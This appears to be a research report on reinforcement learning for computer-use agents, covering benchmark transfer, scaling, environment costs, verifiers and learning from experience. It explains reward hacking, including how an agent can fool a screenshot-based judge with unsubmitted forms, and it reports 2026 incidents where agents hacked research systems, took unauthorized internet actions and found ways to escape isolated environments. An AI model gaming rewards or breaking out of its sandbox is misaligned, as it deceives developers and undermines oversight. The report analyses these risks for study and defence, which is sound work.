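RL doesn't seem to have made the MintAct models better at finding things on the screen. Scores on the four grounding benchmarks, which test whether a model can locate a button or other item in a single screenshot, changed by about a point or less in the final stage. The improvement must have come mostly from choosing better actions, unless the models learned to click more accurately in ways these benchmarks don't measure.

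Two attempts at one task in NorthCUA's training, from a separate run with a 9B model, show what a better choice can look like. The task was to switch the email program Thunderbird to its Tags view, hide the Get Messages button and close the program. Both attempts began with the same five actions. The first then hid the entire header that contained the button, while the second opened the header's menu and unticked only Get Messages. Both agents reported success, but only the second attempt passed the script's check.

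Five of the eight attempts at this task succeeded. NorthCUA's version of GRPO gave each success an advantage of about +0.7 and each failure about −1.2. The update therefore made the correct click more likely and hiding the whole header less likely. Imitating only the successful attempts would have taught the model the correct click but given it no example of the mistake.

### How much the training overlaps with the tests

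MintAct's 3,000 desktop tasks for RL run in the OSWorld environment itself. Gao and colleagues started with a few tasks written by people. An agent attempted these, and a second model used the attempts to propose new tasks that the same environment could support. They repeated this until the tasks covered the environment. They then tested the agent on other tasks in the programs it had trained on.

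NorthCUA's training covered LibreOffice, GIMP, Thunderbird, the media player VLC, the code editor VS Code and web browsers, which are nearly all the applications in OSWorld. Its RL tasks came from the same pool as its demonstrations, so RL gave the models more practice in familiar programs. That practice is useful for someone who mostly works in those programs, but we can infer little from it about how the agent would do in a hospital's booking system, for example. The NorthCUA report lists unfamiliar software as a remaining difficulty, and its benchmarks don't separate programs the models had practised from programs they hadn't.

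Hu and colleagues argue for using RL partly because software changes. A recorded demonstration shows one version of an interface, and the software's developer may later move the buttons or redesign the menus. But RL in a virtual machine usually uses a frozen copy of the software too. RL lets an agent practise recovering from its own mistakes, which may help after a redesign, but the agent still sees only that copy unless the agent's developers update it and resume training.

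### What carries over to other systems and websites

The best evidence that RL can carry over to a new operating system comes from MintAct's results on iPhone tasks. After SFT without any real iPhone data, the 8B model scored 12.8% on the iOSWorld benchmark. RL on Android phones and Ubuntu desktops, with no practice on iOS, nearly doubled its score to 24.8%. However, Android and iOS share many conventions, and the model still failed three quarters of the tasks.

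Training on generated websites also helped the web specialist on real ones. All of its RL tasks took place on sites built by a coding agent. Its score on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, rose from 30.0% to 39.8%. It gained about twice as much on Weblica, whose tasks come from the same project as the training sites, so roughly half of the gain on familiar kinds of websites seems to have carried over to live ones. Some of the live sites may have appeared in its SFT data, but none were used in its RL training.

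Carry-over between phones and desktops was much weaker.

| MintAct-8B | Android phones (AndroidWorld) | Desktops (OSWorld-Verified) | Web (Weblica) | Live websites (Online-Mind2Web) | Function calls (MM-ToolSandBox) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 63.8% | 42.6% | 57.5% | 30.0% | 19.8% |
| After RL on phones only | 67.8% | 44.2% | 59.8% | 28.4% | 24.7% |
| After RL on desktops only | 64.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% | 27.7% | 23.3% |
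| After RL on both | 66.7% | 48.3% | 60.8% | 32.8% | 19.8% |

Practice on phones raised desktop scores by 1.6 points, about a quarter of the gain from practice on desktops. Practice on desktops raised phone scores by 0.9 points, also about a quarter of the gain from practice on phones. These gains are too small for either ratio to be reliable.

On live websites, training on both phones and desktops raised the score by 2.8 points, but training on either one alone lowered it slightly. It isn't obvious why, and some of these changes may be random.

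Gao and colleagues found that joint training had no effect on a benchmark in which the agent calls functions instead of clicking, and they conclude that skills carry over more easily between similar environments. Their other results make this doubtful, because phone training alone added almost 5 points on that benchmark and desktop training alone added 3.5. Either something in the joint training cancelled these gains or the benchmark is too noisy to support the conclusion.

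### When practice makes an agent worse

Gao and colleagues also had coding agents build imitation phone and desktop systems out of web pages. These are cheap to run because they need no virtual machines. RL in them raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 47.6% to 60.3% on AndroidWorld and from 33.9% to 38.6% on OSWorld-Verified. The model had not practised in either, and the project had not previously trained it to use computers.

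The same practice made the model that had already been through SFT worse outside the imitation desktops. Its score on OSWorld-Verified fell from 42.6% to 39.4%, and it also got worse on AndroidWorld. Its score on the imitation desktops rose from 50.0% to 66.4%, so developers who tracked only that score would have thought the training was going well.

Gao and colleagues explain that synthetic practice helps most where a model has had little exposure to the real environment. The iPhone results fit this, since synthetic RL raised the SFT model's score there from 12.8% to 22.3%. So an imitation seems useful when developers can't train an agent on the real software, as long as they can still test it there occasionally.

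### From short tasks to long ones

Skill at short tasks doesn't guarantee skill at long ones, even in similar programs. MAI-Gym-9B, an agent the same size as NorthCUA-Nano, scored 76.2% on OSWorld-Verified, about what Nano scored before RL. On the longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0, MAI-Gym-9B completed 3.7% and Nano, also before RL, completed 12.0%. Nano had already been trained to imitate long, checked workflows, which probably explains much of the difference, although the agents differ in other ways. After RL on NorthCUA's tasks, Nano completed just one more workflow.

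Most of the evidence on whether gains carry over to new software therefore comes from one 8B model that is far weaker than the leading agents. A stronger test would exclude one desktop program from every stage of training, then compare the agent's success in that program before and after RL.

### Returns to scale

Larger models don't clearly gain more from RL. NorthCUA-Pro has about 44 times as many parameters as Nano but gained almost the same number of points. The middle-sized model gained least in both projects, which is probably a coincidence. The number of tasks doesn't explain the differences either, because the projects also differ in their starting scores, rewards and step limits.

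Comparing scores from before and after RL doesn't show whether more RL would help. ComputerRL's second phase raised its score less than half as much as the first. This suggests diminishing returns, but one run with a change of method in the middle isn't enough to establish a trend.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied the question in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They trained language models mainly on mathematics problems and found that scores on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

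R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

Here C is the amount of computing used for RL, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, getting three quarters of the way from R₀ to A takes three times C_mid, getting 90% of the way takes nine times C_mid, and getting all the way would take unlimited computing.

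A model that has gained 2.7 points on this curve could be near its ceiling or at the bottom of the S, with most of the improvement still to come. NorthCUA's before-and-after comparison can't settle which, because it gives only two scores and the curve has four unknowns. Khatri and colleagues also found that some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. A plateau may therefore reflect the limits of one method rather than those of RL in general.

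### Ord's argument about information

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a more general reason for pessimism in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, but a model learning from a pass-or-fail reward may write many thousands of tokens before it receives a single bit of information about whether it succeeded. Ord estimated that this cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, because the model has to do more work for each bit.

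A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information. The average information it provides is its entropy, which is one bit when the agent succeeds half the time, but only 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%.

Computer use seems especially prone to this problem because a single attempt can take minutes and hundreds of steps. One pass through MintAct's 3,000 desktop tasks, with eight attempts at each, would produce at most 24,000 bits of reward, or about three kilobytes, which is less than two pages of plain text. In contrast, NorthCUA's 3,000 long demonstrations contain about 310,000 steps, and imitation gives the agent feedback on its response at each step.

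A reward carries little information, but all of it concerns whether the agent completed the task, whereas most of what a model learns by predicting web pages is irrelevant to a task such as saving a spreadsheet correctly. MintAct's desktop specialist improved by 6.6 points using a reward signal that would fit in a short email if it made one training pass, or in a small document if it made ten. The model already had most of the necessary knowledge, and a little feedback may be enough to teach it which of its existing behaviors work. Developers can also increase the information per attempt by choosing tasks that the agent completes about half the time, as Gao and colleagues did, or by rewarding intermediate steps.

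This reply weakens the argument about information more than the argument about cost, because even a very valuable bit is expensive if a virtual desktop has to run for an hour to produce it. NorthCUA's results on long tasks are consistent with Ord's concern. RL added 3.2 points to Pro's partial score on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 33.0 points from SFT on long workflows. But RL came after SFT and used a limited set of tasks, so the comparison can't show which method uses computing power more efficiently.

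In a second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argued that much of RL's benefit comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning, which makes every later use more expensive. NorthCUA kept the same step limit before and after RL, so its gains don't come from a higher limit, though the model could still have written more at each step.

Neither Ord nor Khatri and colleagues measured computer use. Their work gives reasons to expect diminishing returns, but the performance ceiling and the compute needed to approach it could be quite different for an agent that learns from live software.

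### What the leading laboratories disclose

The published comparisons of models with and without RL come from developers whose models are mostly small or openly available. OpenAI said in January 2025 that the model behind Operator combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through RL, but it didn't publish a score for the model without that training.

Comparing two released models doesn't show how much RL added, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra may differ from their predecessors in size, general training, demonstrations and harness as well as in RL. NorthCUA's tables list even the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models as "undisclosed". An outsider would need one model's scores just before and just after RL, along with the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the amount of computing used.

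NorthCUA-Pro scored 85.9% on OSWorld-Verified after SFT, without a final RL stage. Claude Fable 5 scored practically the same, at 86.0%. This suggests that imitating successful attempts can bring an openly available model to the level of a leading commercial one on short tasks. However, NorthCUA-Pro's Qwen3.5 starting model, and whichever models produced its demonstrations, may have learned a good deal through RL.

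## What limits the supply of tasks, environments and reliable rewards?

If RL on two or three thousand tasks can raise an agent's score by several points, developers have good reason to try a hundred times as many. But for each task, the agent needs working software to practise in and developers need a reliable way to check whether it succeeded, and both are hard to produce in bulk. Running the attempts also takes a lot of hardware. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of this training because of security problems.

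### What goes into a task

In a study for Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use RL environments. In one of their examples, an agent has to make a pivot table showing revenue by region in a copy of Excel. The example requires a written request, a machine running the spreadsheet program, a workbook of believable sales data, and a verifier that compares the agent's table with a reference solution. In the industry, the *environment* is the software and the actions it allows, and a *task* is a request with its verifier. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads the cost of building it.

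Requests are the easiest part to generate. For MintAct, people wrote a small set of desktop tasks and models proposed the rest.

The software is harder to supply, especially for tasks on websites. A company can install LibreOffice on a virtual machine and take a snapshot, but it can't let an agent place thousands of practice orders with a real shop. Many sites would also try to block the agent. Amazon blocks most AI agents and has sued the company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Developers therefore train agents on copies of websites. Gao and colleagues used two kinds of copy for MintAct. The first replays traffic recorded from real browsing sessions, which gives realistic pages but doesn't suit tasks in which the agent changes what the site stores. For those tasks, a coding agent wrote thousands of new websites, which supplied 10,000 RL tasks. Generated sites are cheap but often bad.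 One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that most people produce buggy copies that are useless for training.

Files and accounts have to agree with one another. An expense claim makes sense only if the receipts, bank charges and emails describe the same trip. Generating these records can be better than collecting them, because the program that creates them also specifies what they should look like at the end of the task. For MintAct's function-calling tasks, Gao and colleagues inserted the necessary records into a simulated set of applications and checked whether the agent had changed them correctly.

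A task also has to be the right difficulty, since an agent learns nothing from one that it always passes or always fails. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One said that developers might drop a task once the agent completes it about 70% of the time. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, and a person may have to try it to find out. To screen candidate desktop tasks, Gao and colleagues made eight attempts at each, so choosing their final 3,000 took at least 24,000 attempts before that stage of training began.

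### Running hundreds of desktops at once

MintAct runs more than 200 virtual desktops at once during RL, each with 10 processor cores and 40 GB of memory. Together they use over 2,000 cores and 8 terabytes of memory. A large server with 192 cores has enough cores for only 19 of these desktops, so 200 would need 11 such servers. MintAct also uses more than 100 simulated Android phones, as well as graphics processors to run and train the model.

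The desktops are also slow. Carrying out an action, waiting for the screen to change and taking a new screenshot usually takes seconds, which Gao and colleagues say is much longer than the model needs to choose the action. One pass through 3,000 tasks with eight attempts at each would require 24,000 attempts, or 120 on each of 200 desktops. If an attempt took five minutes, the pass would take 10 hours. At 40 minutes, the time OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, it would take more than three days.

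When training mixes different kinds of software, the agent can also get more practice in fast environments than in slow ones, because the trainer may use whichever attempts finish first. Gao and colleagues had to control the mixture explicitly to prevent this. They also designed the system so that a crashed desktop could restart without interrupting the others.

### Sharing programs between attempts

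Much of this hardware repeats the same work. Eight agents practising in the same online shop usually get eight complete copies of it, though the copies differ only in what each agent has put in its basket. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps one copy of the program running and gives each attempt its own private data.

Each attempt's private data, called a *state capsule*, holds its changes to files, databases, browser profiles and anything else that could affect later screens or the final reward. All the attempts share the original data, which stay unchanged. When an agent reads something, the system combines the original with that agent's changes, and anything the agent writes goes only into its own capsule. To reset an attempt, the system replaces its capsule while the program keeps running.

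The hard part is preventing leaks between attempts. Before a reset, the system stops accepting new actions and waits for the old ones to finish. In a stress test by Yan and colleagues, old and new data mixed in all 100 trials without this precaution and in none with it. The system makes separate copies of anything it can't share safely, so the savings depend on the program.

The next table compares CUA-Sandbox with ordinary Docker environments (Docker is a common tool for running programs in isolation). Eight environments ran at a time. WebArena and VisualWebArena test agents on websites, and VisualWebArena also requires them to interpret images.

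| Measure | WebArena | VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in attempts per second | 2.2 times | 6.2 times | 3.1 times |
| Memory per environment, in MiB | 2,103 to 464 | 1,745 to 190 | 2,654 to 837 |
| Added storage per environment, in MiB | 6,757 to 13 | 6,504 to 13 | 63 to 29 |

The largest savings are on websites. Desktop memory use fell to less than a third in this test, but only by a factor of 1.45 in a separate measurement. Long attempts would probably gain less speed than the table suggests. In the VisualWebArena test, all eight ordinary environments finished within 45 seconds, so preparation time mattered much more than it would in a 40-minute workflow. Yan and colleagues didn't test how many environments could share one machine.

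These figures also can't be applied directly to MintAct's 8 terabytes. Its 40 GB per desktop is an allowance, and some of that memory may have been unused, since the ordinary OSWorld environments in this test used less than 3 GB each.

Sharing is useful only if the agent still learns from software that behaves normally. Yan and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks, and every model scored higher in CUA-Sandbox on all three. On OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 67.3% to 70.6%, and Muse Glimmer, a 30B model, rose from 24.4% to 34.4%. They take this as evidence that sharing preserves performance, but a ten-point rise is odd for a system meant to change only how the software runs. If the two systems were equivalent and the results independent, the chance of all 12 differences favouring CUA-Sandbox would be about 1 in 4,000. Perhaps programs that are already running respond faster.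 Whatever the cause, scores from CUA-Sandbox shouldn't be compared with scores from an ordinary environment.

The training results are more reassuring, because the model seems to have learned just as much in the cheaper system, at least for short tasks. Yan and colleagues trained the same 4B model in each system, then tested both versions in the same reference setup. RL raised the OSWorld score from 21.6% to 25.5% after training in Docker and from 22.2% to 26.0% after training in CUA-Sandbox. The gains on the two web benchmarks were also nearly equal.

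### Scripts and model-based judges

A scripted verifier checks the machine's files and settings directly, but someone has to decide what counts as success for each task. The errors in OSWorld show that careful people can get this wrong.

A model-based judge examines the request and a record of the attempt, usually including screenshots. It needs no special code for each task, so it suits the thousands of requests that a model can generate, but it may miss anything the record doesn't show clearly. The two kinds of verifier can also be used together. When Gao and colleagues collected demonstrations of function calling, they kept an attempt only if a model judged it successful and a program confirmed that the right records had changed.

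In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) tested whether an agent could learn from a judge alone. The judge was Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model that was given only the request and the final screenshot. They generated 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on each of macOS, Windows and Linux, or 7,560 in all. They used two thirds of these for training, along with requests from three existing collections. At $200 each, the low end of the usual price range that Barber and Denain heard, the 5,040 generated training tasks would have cost about $1 million to buy.

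They reserved the other third of the tasks to measure how often the judge was wrong. A *false positive* is a failed attempt that the judge approves, and a *false negative* is a successful one that it rejects. Suppose the agent completes a hard task 5% of the time, so 1,000 attempts include 50 successes and 950 failures. If both error rates are 10%, the judge approves 45 of the successes and 95 of the failures, so about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures.

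The agent can still learn from this, because a success is nine times as likely to earn a reward as a failure. Sumyk and Kosovan write the judge's verdict as r̃, the true result as r\*, the false-negative rate as e₊ and the false-positive rate as e₋. The average verdict is then

E[r̃ | r\*] = e₋ + D · r\*, where D = 1 − e₊ − e₋.

Solving for the true result gives the corrected reward, r̂ = (r̃ − e₋) / D. If both error rates are 10%, D is 0.8, so an approval gives a reward of 1.125 and a rejection gives −0.125. The average reward is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. The corrected rewards are therefore right on average, though individual rewards are still often wrong.

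Researchers trained UI-TARS, an open computer-use agent, with PPO and tested it on three benchmarks. They trained some versions on all three operating systems together and others on just one system each.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One model, uncorrected reward | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One model, corrected reward | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
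| Separate models, uncorrected reward | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate models, corrected reward | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Even the uncorrected judge raised the OSWorld score by as much as 13.5 points, although the paper's conclusion wrongly states that uncorrected rewards slightly lowered performance there. OSWorld grades with scripts, so the agent can't have learned only how to get higher scores from the judge. The correction added an average of 5.1 points over uncorrected rewards with separate models, but only 1.6 with one model.

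It isn't clear why the correction helped. It subtracts the same number from every reward and divides by another constant, which leaves the ranking of attempts unchanged. GRPO's reward normalization would cancel both steps. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that PPO should also be unaffected in expectation, though the size of the rewards can matter in practice. The correction may have worked like a higher learning rate, or some of the gain may have been luck, since they give only one score for each setup.

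### When the judge's mistakes change what the agent learns

A judge that makes mistakes at random mostly slows learning down, but one that is easier to fool in some ways than in others does more harm.

An agent learning to submit online forms might have two habits. The first is to fill in the form and submit it, which it does correctly half the time. The second is to fill in the form and stop, which never completes the task but leaves a convincing final screenshot. Suppose the judge approves 90% of real successes, 10% of ordinary failures and 70% of these unsubmitted forms. The first habit then earns an average reward of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, while the second earns 0.7, so training favours the habit that never works. Correcting the rewards for the 90% and 10% approval rates changes the averages to 0.5 and 0.75, which leaves the second habit ahead. Only a judge that can check whether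 the form was submitted would fix the problem.

Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the error rates may differ between tasks and may change during training as the agent reaches new kinds of screens. An agent that finds a weakness in the judge will use it more often, so the false-positive rate will rise above the one measured at the start.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward without achieving what the designers wanted. It doesn't require intent to deceive, since RL strengthens whatever earned the reward. Scripts are vulnerable too if they check for something that usually accompanies success instead of success itself. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently described resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One company founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of testing. It remained a top priority even though models had become less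 prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

Long workflows are more expensive to check as well as to run. An OSWorld 2.0 workflow has about 27 checkpoints, and the grading could be too lenient or too strict at each one. A judge that sees only the last screenshot would miss most of the checkpoints.

### The market for environments

AI companies build some environments themselves, to keep their training plans private and avoid paying a supplier's profit margin. They buy others from specialist start-ups, of which the research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 35. Companies such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too, and can quickly recruit many people to write tasks. Software companies are natural partners because they know their own products best.

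Most of the prices quoted to Barber and Denain were between $200 and $2,000 per task, with a few especially complex programming tasks at about $20,000. At $200 to $2,000 each, 2,000 tasks, about as many as NorthCUA used for RL, would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. SemiAnalysis puts a copy of a website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. Three hundred would have cost about $6 million. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment.

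The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year, the largest reported figure. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, if none of it were spent on the software. Barber and Denain compare Anthropic's figure with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. Environments are therefore still a small expense for the largest laboratories, though a university group could hardly afford them.

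Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that laboratories will come to prefer fewer, better tasks. Mechanize sells environments, so it would benefit from this, but its argument is reasonable. According to Barber and Denain, the company estimates that laboratories spend about $2,400 on compute per task during RL. Suppose that a $200 task has an even chance of being useless, while a $2,000 task always works. If a laboratory trains on everything it buys, it spends an average of 2 × ($200 + $2,400) = $5,200 for each useful cheap task, compared with $2,000 + $2,400 = $4,400 for each expensive one.

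The result depends heavily on the cost of computing. If computing cost $240 per task instead of $2,400, the cheap tasks would be much better value, at $880 against $2,240. They would also be better value if developers could find the useless ones with a few trial runs, as they often can when a task is impossible. A lenient verifier is harder to spot because the attempts appear to succeed.

Management may limit supply more than money does. Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to growth. One founder said experts aren't especially hard to find but are hard to supervise. Another interviewee worried about contractors secretly using language models to write the tasks. The interviews were anonymous and covered only 18 people. Some of them sell environments and so have reason to emphasize quality, but buyers made similar complaints.

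The supply of tasks and environments is moving toward work that agents still do badly. Mathematics and programming came first because the answers were easy to check. The interviewees expected strong growth in office workflows, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and in longer tasks that cross several programs. Some buyers use the environments to collect successful attempts for imitation rather than for RL. One founder said that laboratories trailing the leaders were more interested in this because large-scale RL is hard to set up.

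### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on July 20 OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems. These incidents showed that practice environments can be a security risk, at least when the agents in them are good enough at hacking.

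On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL on the latest models intended for release, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company also put its largest planned RL run on hold and restarted it on August 28, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI later explained that the summer pause did not stop all research, because some work resumed under restrictions.

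Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic also paused RL in its higher-risk environments after agents in its test environments took unauthorized actions on the internet. The pause lasted several weeks, and it isn't clear whether all of those higher-risk environments have reopened.

OpenAI paused RL again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that internet access is now barred. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its environments. The agents found previously unknown software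 flaws and ways to communicate between environments that were supposed to be separate.

The two OpenAI pauses with known lengths total 25 days, but the new precautions will last longer. OpenAI says that making its research environments more secure caused "great cost and delays". It now monitors all RL that involves tools for its stronger models, and this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the models. A fixed computing budget for both therefore covers about 83 attempts, down from 100 without monitoring.

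Computer use is probably more exposed to these restrictions than mathematics, because an agent can't practise it without software to act on. The new rules may also conflict with the most efficient ways of providing that software. CUA-Sandbox saves memory by letting attempts share running programs, while OpenAI has been removing shared services that might be vulnerable and requiring stronger separation. Yan and colleagues tested whether ordinary attempts interfered with one another, but not whether a capable agent could deliberately get from one capsule into another. A laboratory would need to know that before using the system to train its strongest models.

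Another delay is still in force, but it concerns pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that on November 30 Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model until at least January. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the delay will last at least six weeks and was not prompted by a security incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

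## Can agents learn from their own experience?

Agents can learn from experience in two ways. Developers can retrain the model on records of past attempts, or the agent can write notes and consult them later while its weights stay fixed. Both methods have raised benchmark scores, but there is little evidence so far that either lets an agent keep improving at the same job for months, as a new employee usually does.

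### The argument for an era of experience

Reinforcement learning (RL) researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make the best-known case for learning from experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that agents will learn mostly by interacting with the world, and that the resulting data will eventually far exceed the human data used today. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton had already argued in 2019 that learning methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat systems built around human intuition.

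Silver and Sutton believe that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. They also think imitation is limited, because human data can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. A model trained only on the physics of 300 years ago would reason in Newton's terms. It would need experiments to reach quantum mechanics, as people did, because more writing from the same period wouldn't lead it there.

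Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more by trial and error, using software that checks whether a proof is valid. It then became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They stress that the data has to improve along with the agent, because a strong agent would soon outgrow any fixed method of generating examples.

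The agents Silver and Sutton describe would have a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot mostly handles short exchanges and carries little from one to the next. These agents would act through software and instruments as well as conversation, and plan by predicting the effects of their actions. Silver and Sutton mention the first computer-use agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as early signs of a shift toward such agents.

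Silver and Sutton also argue that rewards should come from an action's consequences, rather than from an expert who judges the action before seeing them. In their example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it. For an expense claim, the reward would depend on whether the accounts department paid it. To keep such an agent under a user's control, they suggest a second network that selects which signals count toward the user's goal. For a fitness goal, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would then adjust its selection based on how satisfied the user was.

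### Objections

The essay sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own. It says progress from human data is "demonstrably slowing", but gives no measurements. Silver now has a financial interest in the idea. According to a profile of him, *Era of Experience* (2026), he left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round.

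AlphaProof is also a very favorable example because its checker accepts only valid proofs. Most office work has no check that dependable. Silver and Sutton list profit, sales, likes and exam results among the signals that could serve as rewards, but these invite reward hacking. For instance, an agent rewarded for closing support requests could close them without solving anything. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct a bad reward over time. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply on a personal blog, points out that misleading feedback could also make the reward worse. Silver and Sutton concede that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people get fewer chances to intervene when agents work alone for long periods.

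Collecting experience is also slow. If each attempt at a desktop task took five minutes, 100 million attempts would take almost five years on 200 virtual desktops, about as many as Gao and colleagues ran for MintAct, or about five weeks on 10,000. A large laboratory could therefore collect experience on AlphaProof's scale, but it would be expensive, and much of the experience would be worthless without good checks.

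RL has raised high hopes before. RL agents mastered Go, chess and many video games, but Silver and Sutton acknowledge that those methods didn't work beyond simulations with exact rewards, on open-ended problems. They think this is now possible because agents can reason in language and use real software. Agents would still start from human data, as AlphaProof did. It is an open question how much computer-use agents can then improve through experience.

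### How NorthCUA turns attempts into training data

The open-weight NorthCUA models are an example of the first route, in which experience changes the weights. Their developers built a system that creates tasks, runs them, checks the results, keeps the good trajectories and retrains the model. The retrained model can then make new attempts.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes three ways of creating tasks. The first starts with existing software and files. The system picks a function, such as filtering a spreadsheet, and looks for a file where using it makes sense. If a workbook has a column of order statuses, a language model might write a request to show only the pending orders.

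The second starts with requests and tutorials from forums, wikiHow and help pages, which usually assume files that the developers don't have. Someone might ask which orders haven't shipped when the system has a table of orders but no table of shipments. An agent then creates a shipment table that refers to the same orders, and checks that the files, programs and startup instructions fit the request.

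The third starts with tasks that already have reliable checking scripts. An agent extracts part of a task, changes its conditions or combines it with another, and rewrites the script to match. The developers then test the new script on prepared results. If the task is to approve some records and export a summary, the script should reject a result with the right approvals but no summary. These tests guard against faulty scripts like those Epoch AI found in OSWorld.

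Each attempt runs in a fresh virtual machine, while the system prepares machines for later tasks in the background. When the agent stops, the machine stays on so that a script or a judging agent can inspect it. If the task was to export a report as a PDF, the record of the attempt may show that the agent gave the export command, but that doesn't prove that the file exists or contains the right pages. The judge can check by looking for the file and opening it.

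An attempt that finishes the task may still be rejected as a demonstration. The judge also rates wasted steps, side effects and the quality of the process, and the developers set different standards for different purposes. For example, they can exclude detours from data meant to teach efficiency but keep them in data meant to teach recovery. The selected attempts averaged roughly 40 steps in the first, broad stage of training and about 100 in the later stage on long workflows.

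Two attempts at one task suggest what NorthCUA-Mini learned from the long workflows in its second stage of training. A student has images of five exam questions and wants the agent to find the papers they came from. Before the second stage, the model matched one question to the wrong paper because the topic was similar. It delivered all five named files but earned only 10% of the credit, after 243 decisions. After the second stage, it compared the exact wording of the questions, found one of the papers in the Trash and earned full credit after 124 decisions. Training may not explain the whole difference, though, because the two runs used different versions of the task's data and different text-recognition settings.

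In the last step, the improved model makes more attempts. RL does this repeatedly on a prepared set of tasks, with modest gains. But the published scores cover only one pass through the three training stages, so they don't show whether a second full cycle, with new tasks and demonstrations, would bring another large improvement or a much smaller one.

### Reaching tasks that every attempt fails

An agent that learns only from its successful attempts can't learn from a task it never completes. When Gao and colleagues collected desktop demonstrations for MintAct, they dropped tasks that the demonstrating model had failed. NorthCUA's developers instead return to failed tasks that seem valid and make use of the earlier attempts.

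Agents can carry knowledge from one attempt to the next in the form of a written skill. In one recorded case, an agent had to build a sales dashboard in LibreOffice Calc with vertical columns in particular colors. Its first skill specified columns but didn't explain the settings. The agent set the Vertical option to True, which produced horizontal bars. It fixed this but left the columns in the default blue and red, so the result failed the final check. A revised skill included the correct setting, instructions for assigning the colors, and a step for inspecting the chart afterward. A new attempt with this skill, starting from the original files, passed all 26 checks.

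Before a skill is ready for reuse, another agent normally has to test it by following the instructions exactly as written. This matters because the agent that wrote them may have misunderstood why something worked, or left out a step that it had already done.

The developers can also reuse finished work in later attempts. A planning agent divides a long task into milestones, each with its own check. When an attempt passes a check, the system saves the virtual machine and the agent's record of what it has done, so later attempts can start from there. In another recorded case, the agent had to model a greenhouse café in the 3D program Blender. One attempt built a roof ring that missed its posts, and a later one put the solar cells in the wrong place. Other attempts passed these stages, and the system saved their work. Three attempts to finish the model then started from the same saved version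 of the furnished café. One left the glass opaque and failed, and the other two passed.

Saving progress can greatly reduce the number of tries an agent needs to finish a task. Suppose a task has three stages and the agent gets each one right 20% of the time, so it completes the whole task in only 0.8% of attempts. If it restarted after every failure, it would need an average of 125 attempts, or about 155 tries at individual stages. If it saved each milestone and resumed from there, it would need about 15 tries. This assumes that a saved milestone is a sound basis for the next stage. If a check misses an early mistake, every later attempt builds on it, so the original script still has to approve the finished task.

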